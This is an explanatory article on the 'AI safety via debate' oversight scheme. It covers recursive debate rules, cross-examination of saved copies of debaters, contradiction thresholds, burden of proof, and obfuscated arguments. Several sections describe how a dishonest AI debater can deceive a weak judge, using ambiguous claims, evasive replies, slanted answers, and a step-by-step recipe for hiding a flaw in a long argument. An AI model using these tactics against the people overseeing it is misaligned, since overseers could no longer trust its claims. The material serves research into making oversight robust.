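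2. Both simultaneously object to any parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. Challenging an objection means staking the debate on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.
5. If nobody has challenged an objection, or the debate has reached its limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

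The judge can read the earlier rounds to understand what the last claims mean, but the verdict should be about the final round.

In the team's example, the debaters first disagree about whether there are 9 or 8 primes up to 20, then whether there are 5 or 4 up to 10, and finally whether there are 2 or 1 between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater can exploit the wording of the last claim, because 5 is prime and "between" may or may not include it. To stop debaters from changing what they meant, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question isolated copies of its opponent.

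The team hadn't decided how to choose among several challenged objections, so for the time being they let the dishonest debater choose, as the hardest case. An honest debater with full knowledge of the subject should still win whichever one its opponent picks, because it objects only to false claims and challenges only false objections. But it has to be right about all of them, since its opponent can pick any one it got wrong.

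Ruling only on the last small claim can also make an honest debater lose the whole debate for mistakenly challenging a valid objection to a side point. In 2020, Christiano told Demski that the team had revised this part of the rules. After settling the smaller question, the debaters would return to the original one and could then make new arguments or concede. A debater who had made an indefensible claim about the original question would still be penalized for it, in addition to whatever it had won or lost in the smaller debate.

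For its own experiments, Anthropic (2023) instead chose a design in which the judge reads one continuous dialogue and evaluates the entire argument, without having to focus on a single crux. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but some questions then take an enormous amount of work to resolve, and others may be impossible to resolve.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Even a small claim can be hard for a layperson to judge when it concerns buoyancy instead of addition. Telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest helps, because the judge can then look for evidence of a lie. Barnes and colleagues thought this was much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

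If the judge assumes that one side is perfectly honest, a proven lie decides the debate. If the first speaker has lied, the second must be the honest one, and the first speaker's chance of being right falls to zero. In the earlier example of voting by opinion, a proven falsehood lowered that chance only from 90% to 78%, because the judge allowed for debaters with the right answer sometimes saying false things.

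The assumption also settles every claim the debaters agree on, because if one of them never says anything false, any claim both accept must be true. That saves a lot of space in a debate with 250-character arguments. But two copies of one network may share a mistaken belief, and the judge would then accept it as true even though neither tried to deceive anyone.

The assumption is often false, but the team's argument from optimal play requires only that the judge prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Suppose honesty beats any liar in 55% of debates, and the judge always prefers liar A to liar B. B can switch to honesty and win 55% of the time instead of never. A then wins only 45% of the time, and can raise this to 50% by becoming honest too. After that, neither gains by going back to lying, so both end up honest even though the judge preferred one liar to the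 other.

This argument assumes that B can find the honest strategy, so the team's worry that training may not reward B for lying a little less applies here too.

One reader of their report thought this reward might arise anyway. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. Suppose that in each round B has a 20% chance of exposing a lie by A, and A has a 10% chance of exposing a lie by B. Because B lies less, it catches A first in about 64% of debates, while A catches B first in about 29% and they catch each other in the same round in the other 7%.

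However, B would do just as well by telling lies that are harder to expose. The reader also pointed out that a lot depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about something irrelevant, because a debater caught in a lie will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

Some recent evidence suggests that debaters may fail to learn what the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters on questions about long passages. One model broke a claim into smaller ones, the other estimated the probability that each was true, and the first then chose which one to pursue. Much stronger models checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote. Although the rewards followed the theory closely, training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited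 weaknesses in the probability estimates or settled into play that conveyed no information.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between equilibrium incentives and how models learn, not merely to the models' size. That is hard to establish with models this small. In a comparison run without training, the estimating model sometimes failed to give a valid probability. No judge in the experiment had to assume that a debater was honest, so the results support the general worry about training but don't test this instruction.

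### What silence and concession tell the judge

A recursive debate follows only one path, so most of its claims go untested, and the judge needs some way to interpret a claim that a debater leaves unchallenged. Christiano proposed a rule to Demski that depends on how much of the debate is left. With no time left, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 steps remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of N steps, and answer accordingly.

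In the eight-number example, an unchallenged total is good evidence if enough rounds remain to reach a single pair, because the opponent could have exposed any error. With a million numbers and three rounds left, the debaters could only narrow the dispute to 125,000 numbers, so an unchallenged total is almost no evidence.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to the end of a debate. If a debater says at the last step that X is true because of Y and Z, the judge shouldn't accept this unless Y, Z and the inference to X are all self-evident. "I don't know but I suspect X" is then a better answer than "definitely X".

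Demski asked whether debaters would have any reason to support their claims, or to do so honestly. Christiano answered that a debater who justifies its answer should beat one who neither gives a justification nor challenges the other's. This would reverse the result of Demski's imaginary debate. A dishonest justification might work at first, but the opponent would learn to challenge it.

Demski also worried that a debater could argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose. Christiano replied that the judge would be very uncertain at the bottom of such an argument, and that this uncertainty would carry up to the conclusion. This works if the judge keeps in mind how little the debate has tested, which is hard for a layperson with ten minutes.

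Kosoy had argued that judges should report their honest opinion, and Demski asked how Christiano's rule related to that. Christiano thought the two approaches would eventually agree. If debate works, the better answer wins at equilibrium, and a judge who believes that debate works will honestly believe the winner. He added that this agreement follows from debate working and isn't part of the argument that debate works.

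Christiano accepted that his rule would be wrong early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to win by much in the remaining steps. He said the open research question is basically what a judge can infer when two different answers both survive N steps.

Concession is harder to interpret than silence. When a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that each objection would more likely than not have succeeded, and that there were no other obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted. They were fairly sure this instruction was wrong, since a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, for example, should raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

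Suppose the objection would succeed 20% of the time. Because the winner of the next round wins the debate, challenging the objection would reduce the honest debater's chance of winning from 90% to 80%. If conceding would reduce it only to 85%, the debater should concede. The judge then hears that the objection was probably valid, even though it would have failed 80% of the time.

If the judge follows the instruction and counts the concession heavily against the honest debater, conceding might leave that debater with only 60%. The debater would then do better to challenge the objection, and debaters would concede only much stronger objections. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer, a problem the team left open.

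By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules so that a debater must give up a small part of its score to pursue a claim. Previously, the debater who picked the next claim was chosen at random, which allowed the dishonest one to keep returning to the same question, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Under the new rule, the debate ends if neither debater will give up the score. If only one will, it chooses the next claim, and if both will, a random draw decides which of them chooses. This makes it clearer why a debate ended, since neither debater thought another round was worth the lost score.

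### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true. In their example, "The King of France is bald", debaters could spend a whole debate on whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false, since France has no king. Under the revised rules, the judge decides which of two answers to a question is better. "France has no king" is a better answer to "Is the King of France bald?" than "yes" or "no". Each debater supports its main answer with several smaller questions and answers, and the opponent can propose a different answer to any of them.

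The physics puzzles could be ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano added a question-definer, whom debaters could ask what the puzzle meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

A comparison is easier than a ruling on truth, because the judge can prefer one answer without thinking it is exactly right. But a comparison also leaves more to the judge's taste. If one answer is vague but safe and the other is precise but slightly wrong, two reasonable judges may disagree about which is better.

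Having the judge pick the better answer rewards exaggeration when the answers are probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The judge prefers the exaggerated figure whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a score for how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. Exaggerating therefore loses the debater about 0.09 per claim on average.

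Recursion also works poorly on an argument whose parts are all true but whose conclusion is false. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the water level falls when the ice cube with the air bubble melts, because part of the bubble is below the waterline and the bubble disappears as the ice melts. Both statements about the bubble can be true, so the honest debater has no false claim to pursue. But the water level stays the same. A floating ice cube displaces its own weight of water, and the air adds almost nothing to that weight, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface.

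Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add one more question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which main answer is better? The honest debater can take this question into the next round and explain why the opponent's true statements don't support the opponent's conclusion. In the ice cube example, the honest debater could ask whether the bubble changes the cube's weight, and whether anything besides weight affects how much water the cube displaces. The debaters can then break the dispute about framing into smaller claims, like any other dispute. But if the debate runs out of rounds first, the judge has to compare the two framings as a whole, which is the kind of judgement that recursion was supposed to avoid.

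## Defeat by contradiction under cross-examination

Suppose a debater says in one round that the first half of the eight-number list adds up to 51, and in a later round that it adds up to 49. The two statements can't both be true, and the judge can see this without adding up the numbers. A rule that makes this debater lose is therefore neutral.

However, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two statements is false, and the judge doesn't know which. In this case both are false, because the true figure is 50. The debater may still be right about the main question, if it correctly gave the total as 91 and then contradicted itself about one half. Its opponent may also be wrong, for example by defending a total of 90.

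The judge needs a reason beyond the contradiction itself to declare the debater the loser. OpenAI's team supplied one by telling judges to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. A designer could also defend the rule by its effect on training. A debater who loses whenever its opponent exposes a contradiction has to keep to one story, and the opponent can then look for the flaw in it. But some people accept certain contradictions and may not agree that the rule is neutral.

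The rule can work even when nobody has found the mistake in an argument. Suppose an inventor claims that a box produces endless electricity, and the opponent can't find the flaw in the design. The opponent can ask a separate copy of the inventor, with no memory of the debate, whether any machine can produce energy from nothing. If the copy says no, the inventor has contradicted itself. Recursion alone would fail here, because the opponent wouldn't know which part of the design to challenge. But if the inventor sincerely believes in the box, its copy may say yes, and then there is no contradiction to show.

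### One claim with two meanings

Contradictions in real debates are rarely as obvious as two different numbers. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could avoid them by making ambiguous claims. Suppose a debater wants to prove Y, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X has one reading, X₁, that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another, X₂, that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges X, the dishonest one says it meant X₁. If the honest debater challenges the step from X to Y, the dishonest one says it meant X₂. A recursive debate follows only one of these challenges, so the judge never sees both defences.

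This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

The team met the problem in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses: the ice together with its air bubble, and the ice alone. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams, so that the iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water. At first, ice displaces 700 of these and air displaces 200. When water replaces the air, the ice sinks until it displaces all 900 by itself. The displacement of the ice alone has increased, but the total is the same, so nothing spills.

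The dishonest debater can say it meant the ice alone if the honest one denies that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air together if the honest one denies that the water spills over.

The honest debater can try to explain this to the judge, but has to cover both uses of the phrase and how they differ. This sometimes worked in the team's debates, but not reliably. The phrase has other ambiguities. "Displacement" may or may not include displaced air, and "weight" may or may not allow for the slight lift that the surrounding air gives the iceberg. Four such ambiguities, with two readings each, would give 16 possible meanings.

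The judge can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too when an argument is limited to 250 characters. Recursion makes this worse by separating small claims from the context that explained them. If a claim had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one its opponent meant. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem when clearing it up takes more text than the judge has time to read.

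### Questioning an earlier copy

In cross-examination, debaters ask these questions out of the judge's sight. Under the team's rules, a debater can, instead of making an argument, ask a question of up to 200 characters about something its opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after writing that text, answers in up to 200 characters. The debater can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.

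The copy doesn't know what happens later in the debate, including which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that part.

It is fairly easy to question an AI debater without letting it see the earlier debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that designers can either run several copies of a language model or query one model with the earlier messages removed from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a narrower form of cross-examination, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate, asks it to commit to calling a statement true or false, and then carries the answer back into the debate. This leaves less room for vagueness, but it can trap an honest debater that has good reason to reject both answers.

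*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combines cross-examination with transparency tools, which let one debater inspect the other's internal workings. In its example, Bob questions a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. With the tools, a debater could also examine such a copy for signs of deception, so a liar could be caught even if its story were consistent.

Elizabeth Barnes said on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, that questioning saved copies was one of the things that made the team's rules feel much more promising. This technique also weakens the comparison with human debating, since nobody can save a copy of a human debater from before a difficult question.

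### Are there nine primes up to 20, or eight?

The team's debate about primes shows how the questioning works. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, because there are three from 0 to 5 and two between 5 and 10. It can defend both numbers by counting 5 twice, listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second.

Before deciding what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =, and every possible definition gives the honest debater something to challenge.

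| Lower range | Upper range | Primes in each | What the honest debater challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to and including 5 | Above 5, up to 10 | 2, 3, 5 and 7 | There is one prime in the upper range, not two |
| Up to and including 5 | From 5 to 10 | 2, 3, 5 and 5, 7 | The ranges overlap, so adding the counts is a mistake |
| Below 5 | From 5 to 10 | 2, 3 and 5, 7 | There are two primes in the lower range, not three |

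In the team's version, the copy defines the range as above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater then challenges the claim that the range contains two primes and shows the judge this definition. The only prime in the range is 7, so the dishonest debater loses.

The dishonest debater loses this debate because it made a false claim and could no longer change what the claim meant. It never contradicts itself, but the rule against contradictions still matters because if it later said that 5 was in the range after all, the honest debater could quote the copy's answer to show the contradiction.

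### Consistent, inconsistent and evasive replies

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. The dishonest debater has three ways to reply.

The dishonest debater can be consistent. If its copies usually say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more total displacement. If they usually say "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Either way, the honest debater knows where the flaw is before it commits to a challenge.

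The dishonest debater can answer inconsistently, with some copies giving one definition and some giving the other. The honest debater then shows the judge two answers that can't both be right. The judge can see that the answers differ without knowing any physics, but may need some to see why the difference matters.

The dishonest debater can be **evasive**, and say that neither definition is correct or that the question makes no sense. The team hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question to meet these complaints, then quote the exchange to show that its opponent was being unhelpful. This is the weakest of the team's three responses, because an evasive reply contradicts nothing. The judge has to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, and sometimes it is. For example, an honest debater would also refuse to say whether the King of France is bald, because France has no king.

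However, the team had a better answer for cases where the dishonest debater later uses the claim. If it won't say whether C is true, it shouldn't be able to rely on C afterward, because its opponent can quote the refusal. The judge only has to notice that the argument depends on a claim the debater wouldn't endorse, and can do so without knowing whether C is true or whether the refusal was reasonable.

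Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but their evidence was a few worked examples rather than a measured improvement in verdicts. They also thought some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The claim that cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP concerns the same problem of ambiguity, on a much larger scale. Without cross-examination, a program could find the winner of any debate by trying every possible exchange in turn and reusing the same memory each time, so it would never need much more memory than one transcript takes up.

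Now suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps and holds so much data in memory that a full description of its state at any moment would be longer than the whole debate. The dishonest debater gives a false final state and also describes the state halfway through. Its descriptions must be short, so a huge number of different states fit each one.

At first, the honest debater can find out which half of the computation to challenge by asking its opponent for one bit of the midpoint state. The midpoint state that follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the one that leads to the false ending, so the honest debater asks about that bit. After a few rounds, though, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose start and end are both described only vaguely. Enormous numbers of midpoint states fit one end or the other, though possibly none fits both, and no practical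 number of questions will show which half contains the mistake.

Cross-examination solves this by letting the honest debater question copies of the dishonest debater as it was at the start of the game. The honest debater can ask, for example, for the seventh bit of the state at step 1,000. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so its answer can't depend on it. If the copies give one value more often than the other for every bit, their most common answers form a complete history of the computation, as if the dishonest debater had written one down in advance.

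A history with a false ending must contain a wrong step. The honest debater steers the debate to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the opponent confirms the bits, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the opponent changes one, the honest debater asks fresh copies for that bit. Each copy gives the original value more than half the time, so the chance that none of ten copies contradicts the new claim is less than 1 in 1,000.

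The judge can therefore settle a dispute about an exponentially long record by reading only a small part of it. Complexity theorists already knew that questioning two provers who can't communicate gives a limited verifier this power.

The argument assumes that each debater knows what the other knows. A computation of 2³⁰ steps has more than a billion places where the mistake might be, and the honest debater can't ask about all of them, so it has to know in advance what the copies would say. Barnes and colleagues thought this reasonable because the two debaters are copies of each other. One reader disagreed, arguing that two copies of the same person racing to solve different puzzles would each work on their own puzzle and know little about the other's. A suggestion in reply was to build both debaters on the same running network, so that they share its intermediate calculations as well as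 what it learned in training. It is uncertain whether this would give each debater a full view of the other's plans.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* adds that the NEXP result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination still helps when the honest debater has realistic limits, but the gain is smaller. One debater writes out the entire computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The judge in the paper's protocol without cross-examination has to read complete intermediate states, which may be very long.

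### Substitutes for copying a person

OpenAI's experiments used human debaters, so the team had to imitate cross-examination by other means. They came up with two substitutes.

With **good-faith backtracking**, a debater can object when an answer isn't what they expected. The debate then returns to the round the question was about, the person who gave the answer confirms it, and the two replay the debate from there. If a debate finishes without backtracking, each debater has been able to predict all the answers that mattered, which has the same effect as committing to them in advance. The method depends on cooperation, because a losing debater could backtrack repeatedly. In the worst case, the debate could take exponentially long.

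The other substitute uses **teams of two**. Suppose Alice debates Bob while their partners, Amy and Ben, wait outside. Alice and Bob can write notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the debate, she can challenge it. Ben then comes in, reads the debate only up to the text that the question was about, and answers the same question. Amy reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which is Ben's. If she is right, her team wins.

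The idea is that Amy can only tell the answers apart if Bob's differs in some predictable way, for example by being more convenient for him. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this, and one reader of their report found a serious flaw. Amy has a 50% chance of being right even if she guesses, so a team gains by issuing a challenge whenever it expects to win less than half the time, and even an honest Bob could then lose by chance.

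Requiring Amy to guess correctly on five different questions would cut a blind guesser's chance of passing to about 3%. But if Bob is changing his answers and Amy has an 80% chance of spotting this on each question, she would get all five right only 33% of the time.

The same reader noticed that a challenge also passes information. Amy reads more of the debate than Ben does, so Alice may issue a challenge just to bring her partner up to date. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team may use it early so that the honest team can't.

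### How much disagreement should count

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the judge needs to know how much variation counts as a contradiction. Suppose five copies of a dishonest debater answer independently, and each has an 80% chance of giving its main answer and a 20% chance of giving a conflicting one. All five will agree about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) and differ about 67% of the time. Five copies of an honest debater that each slip 2% of the time will also differ about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵).

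If any difference means defeat, an honest debater who faces ten of these questions will lose about 64% of debates. The rule is too strict, and it works better if it tolerates some disagreement.

| Answers per question | Conflicting answers needed for defeat | Dishonest debater loses | Honest debater loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 18% |
| 20 | 3 | 79% | 0.7% |

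Requiring two conflicting answers out of five before a debater loses protects the honest debater but lets the dishonest one escape about three-quarters of the time. Requiring three out of 20 protects the honest debater and usually catches the dishonest one.

The judge can only use a threshold like this if they see all the answers, or at least a count. Under the team's rules, a debater chooses which answer to show the judge. In ten tries, it will find a slip by an honest opponent 18% of the time, and the judge won't know that the other nine answers agreed. But showing every answer gives the judge much more to read, since 20 answers of 200 characters come to 4,000 characters, or 16 times the length of an argument.

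These figures also depend on how well the dishonest debater has practised. If its copies agree 99% of the time, five of them will differ in only 4.9% of sets, about half as often as the honest debater's copies. Any threshold that catches this debater will catch honest ones more often. The honest debater then has to find the flaw in the dishonest debater's story, as in the debate about primes.

Debaters can also exploit tolerance. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found that a debater in a cross-examination protocol for probabilistic computations could slant its answers slightly without losing.

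The judge's own mistakes add to the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares two ways to simulate the gap between people and much more capable AI systems. Researchers can hide information from the judge, which leaves its reasoning intact, or use a weaker model as the judge. A weaker model may reason so poorly about the arguments that the training signal becomes very noisy. The choice matters a lot for contradictions, because noticing one takes reasoning more than knowledge.

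Suppose the judge notices a difference in 80% of the sets of five answers that really differ, but also sees one in 10% of the sets that don't. If a debater loses whenever the judge sees a difference, the dishonest debater's chance of losing on a question falls from 67% to 57%, and the honest debater's rises from 9.6% to about 17%.

### When two answers mean the same thing

Counting contradictions assumes that someone can tell which answers actually conflict. A program that compared answers word for word would treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction. In the two-team version, Amy's guess was partly a way to avoid this problem, because she has little basis for a guess when the answers differ only in wording.

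A reader suggested using yes-or-no questions instead, with Bob losing if his answer differs from Ben's. Nobody then has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and a team gains nothing from a blind guess. But these questions can miss a kind of cheating that open questions catch. For example, in a game where Alice asks questions about Bob's secret word, Bob can change the word whenever she gets close, as long as the new one fits all his earlier answers. If Alice could ask Bob and Ben for the word itself, Bob would need to have chosen one and written it in his notes. With yes-or-no questions, he has more room to keep changing it.

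Bob and Ben might also agree to answer "yes" to everything, so that their answers never differ. Alice can counter this by wording her questions so that a "yes" helps her. In the iceberg debate, she could ask whether "displacement" leaves out the air, and a "yes" would commit Bob to that definition. Another countermeasure was to reverse the question at random for one of them. If Bob is asked whether an animal is a dog and Ben is asked whether it is not a dog, two "yes" answers contradict each other. This works only if the question has a clear opposite and neither of them can tell which version they were given.

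The person who proposed yes-or-no questions also saw that Alice could abuse them by asking something so abstruse that two honest people might well disagree, such as an elaborate version of the question about a tree falling in a forest. If honest copies split 60 to 40 on such a question, five of them will give conflicting answers 91% of the time. The rules could let the copies answer "unclear", but a dishonest debater would use that answer too.

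An honest debater can also look inconsistent if it uses a word or symbol in two senses. One reader gave the example of a calculation in which x is 2 before squaring and 4 afterwards. Copies of the debater from different rounds could give different values for x and both be right. The team's rules give some protection, because each copy comes from the moment when the debater wrote the text in question, so it can give the value x had there. The judge would still need to see where each answer came from.

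### Slips that don't matter

If any contradiction means defeat, a debater that argues correctly about the iceberg can still lose by contradicting itself about who first explained why things float. Debaters trained under this rule would learn to ask about trivia, hoping their opponent contradicts itself.

A judge who can excuse contradictions that don't matter has to decide which ones do. This is harder than noticing a contradiction, and it leaves more room for the judge's prior opinions to affect the verdict.

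One compromise is to count a contradiction only if it involves a claim that the debater's argument needs. The judge can cross out the claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. Without the claim that the displacement increases, nothing connects the sinking ice to the spilled water, so a contradiction about displacement counts. A contradiction about the history of the subject doesn't, because the argument still holds when those claims are removed. This is a narrower decision than whether the water spills over, but the judge still has to follow the argument well enough to see what it depends on.

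### Why there may be no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues suspected that a debate with cross-examination might have no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does better if its copies all give the same answer, so that they don't contradict each other, and if its opponent can't predict that answer. But the opponent is also a copy, so whatever lets the dishonest debater's copies predict each other also lets the opponent predict them.

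They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must choose the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate in secret. If one team settles on rock, the other plays paper, and the first then does better by switching to scissors. Players in the ordinary game avoid this cycle by choosing at random, but two teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. A team can always do better by settling on a single move, which the other team can then beat.

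Without an equilibrium for training to approach, debaters may keep changing how they answer as each adapts to the other's latest habits. The team also worried that a dishonest debater could use cross-examination to delay or confuse the debate until it ended in something like a draw.

Honest debaters have an easier task because their copies can coordinate by saying what they believe, and they lose nothing if the opponent predicts their answers. This works for a question such as whether the range includes 5, where the debater meant something definite when it wrote the claim. But if the debater never considered the point, its copies have to make up an answer and may give different ones.

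## Defeat for a claim left unproven

If a dishonest debater's copies all give the same answers, cross-examination produces no contradiction to show the judge. The debate may then end with a claim that nobody has proved or refuted, and the judge still has to name a loser. The burden of proof determines who loses in such cases. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution bears it, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence is inconclusive.

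### Who loses when nothing is settled

When one debater makes an argument and the other criticises it, either one can bear the burden of proof. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues put it on the critic, so the judge assumed the argument was correct if the critic couldn't show a flaw. The burden can instead fall on the arguer, who then loses unless they show that every step holds. The judge can apply either rule without settling the main question, by checking only whether the critic has exposed a false step or whether the arguer has supported each one.

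Either rule can defeat an honest debater. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is the critic and, as in the debate about a list of numbers, has to guess which half to challenge in each round. It must guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the false step, a 1 in 1,024 chance. With the burden on the critic, it loses on average 1,023 of every 1,024 such debates, even though it is right in all of them.

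Now suppose the honest debater is the arguer. Its argument has 1,000 independent steps, and it is 99.9% sure of each. The chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A critic who has found no mistake can still say that there probably is one, and the arguer would have to agree. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the arguer would need to be about 99.99% sure of each step. An arguer who bears the burden of proof gets no credit for a true conclusion if a step fails.

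It is also unclear when the arguer could stop supporting a claim. One reader of the 2020 update by Barnes and Christiano remarked that all arguments rest on necessarily unproven assumptions. A critic can therefore keep asking for support until the arguer has none left.

| What the honest debater does | Critic must find the flaw | Arguer must show every step |
|---|---|---|
| Defends a long, sound argument | Wins | Loses |
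| Attacks a long argument with one hidden flaw | Loses | Wins |

To choose the right rule, the judge would have to know which row of the table applies. Checking a few steps hardly helps. A judge might start out thinking that a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. If the judge checks one step at random and finds it correct, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to 49.98%. After 512 correct steps, it is still one in three.

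Training could make either rule work worse over time. Dishonest debaters have a reason to write long arguments with hidden flaws if the critic bears the burden of proof, and to dispute every claim without proving anything themselves if the arguer bears it.

### Building an argument with a hidden flaw

Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best move is too hard to compute. An obfuscated argument creates this situation on purpose. Barnes and Christiano describe a method for building one that goes roughly as follows:

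1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that an honest debater might plausibly make this claim, and that it would help your case if the judge accepted it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
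5. Defend both of those points in the same way, and keep going.

By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that the judge lets it assume. With enough false claims, it can easily defend a false answer.

The method is easiest to follow in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement F. Let A be a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, either the implication (if A is true) or A itself (if A is false).

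The debater then defends A using another uncertain statement, B. It claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. It defends "A implies F" in the same way, using a third uncertain statement, C. This gives four claims, and again exactly one is false.

| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | If B implies A, then A |
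| True | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| True | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

If B and C are as uncertain as A, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims, so ten levels give the 1,024 steps of the earlier example. The critic knows from the start that F is false, but this never helps it choose between the two halves.

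### A number that nobody in the debate can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. A quick test can show that it is composite (a product of smaller primes) without finding those primes. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether such primes exist.

The honest debater reports that the test returns "composite". To show that the test can be trusted, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

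The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The example works best if the debaters consider only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. A product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor in that range, so exactly one of the two claims is false.

The honest debater knows that one of them must be false but can't say which. If it could reliably tell, it could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand rounds. It can only say that its own argument is good, so some step of the other argument must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma.

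If the debaters keep breaking down their arguments, they reach a small claim that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The claim is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, where it is wrong only in the rare case that the debaters happen to land on the factor. A judge who looks at one small claim therefore can't tell the two arguments apart.

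Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Someone who knows enough mathematics could, because this proof is short. The problem is harder when the honest argument is also long, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

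### Pipes, intervals and icebergs

Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues encountered the problem in 2019, in a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes played both sides. The dishonest side relied on the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. Arguing the honest side, Barnes was pretty sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

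The honest side also had a simpler argument about perpetual motion, which the judge might have found more convincing. The team didn't want to rely on it, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments instead of ruling on one small claim.

They also described a case in which the debaters count how many numbers in a long interval have some property. Suppose the debaters can count exactly within a block of 1,000 numbers but can only estimate the count for anything longer. The interval contains 1,024 blocks, and the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8. It estimates the count for each half, finds that the estimates fall short of its total by about 8, and adds half the difference to each, so each half is on average 4 too high. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so it picks one at random.

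The average overstatement halves each round. After ten rounds, the debate has reached a single block, and the average overstatement is 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. Since counts are whole numbers, the dishonest debater's figure for that block is probably exactly right, so the judge checks it and finds no mistake. In effect, the argument contained about eight errors, and random halving leaves about one after three rounds and usually none after ten.

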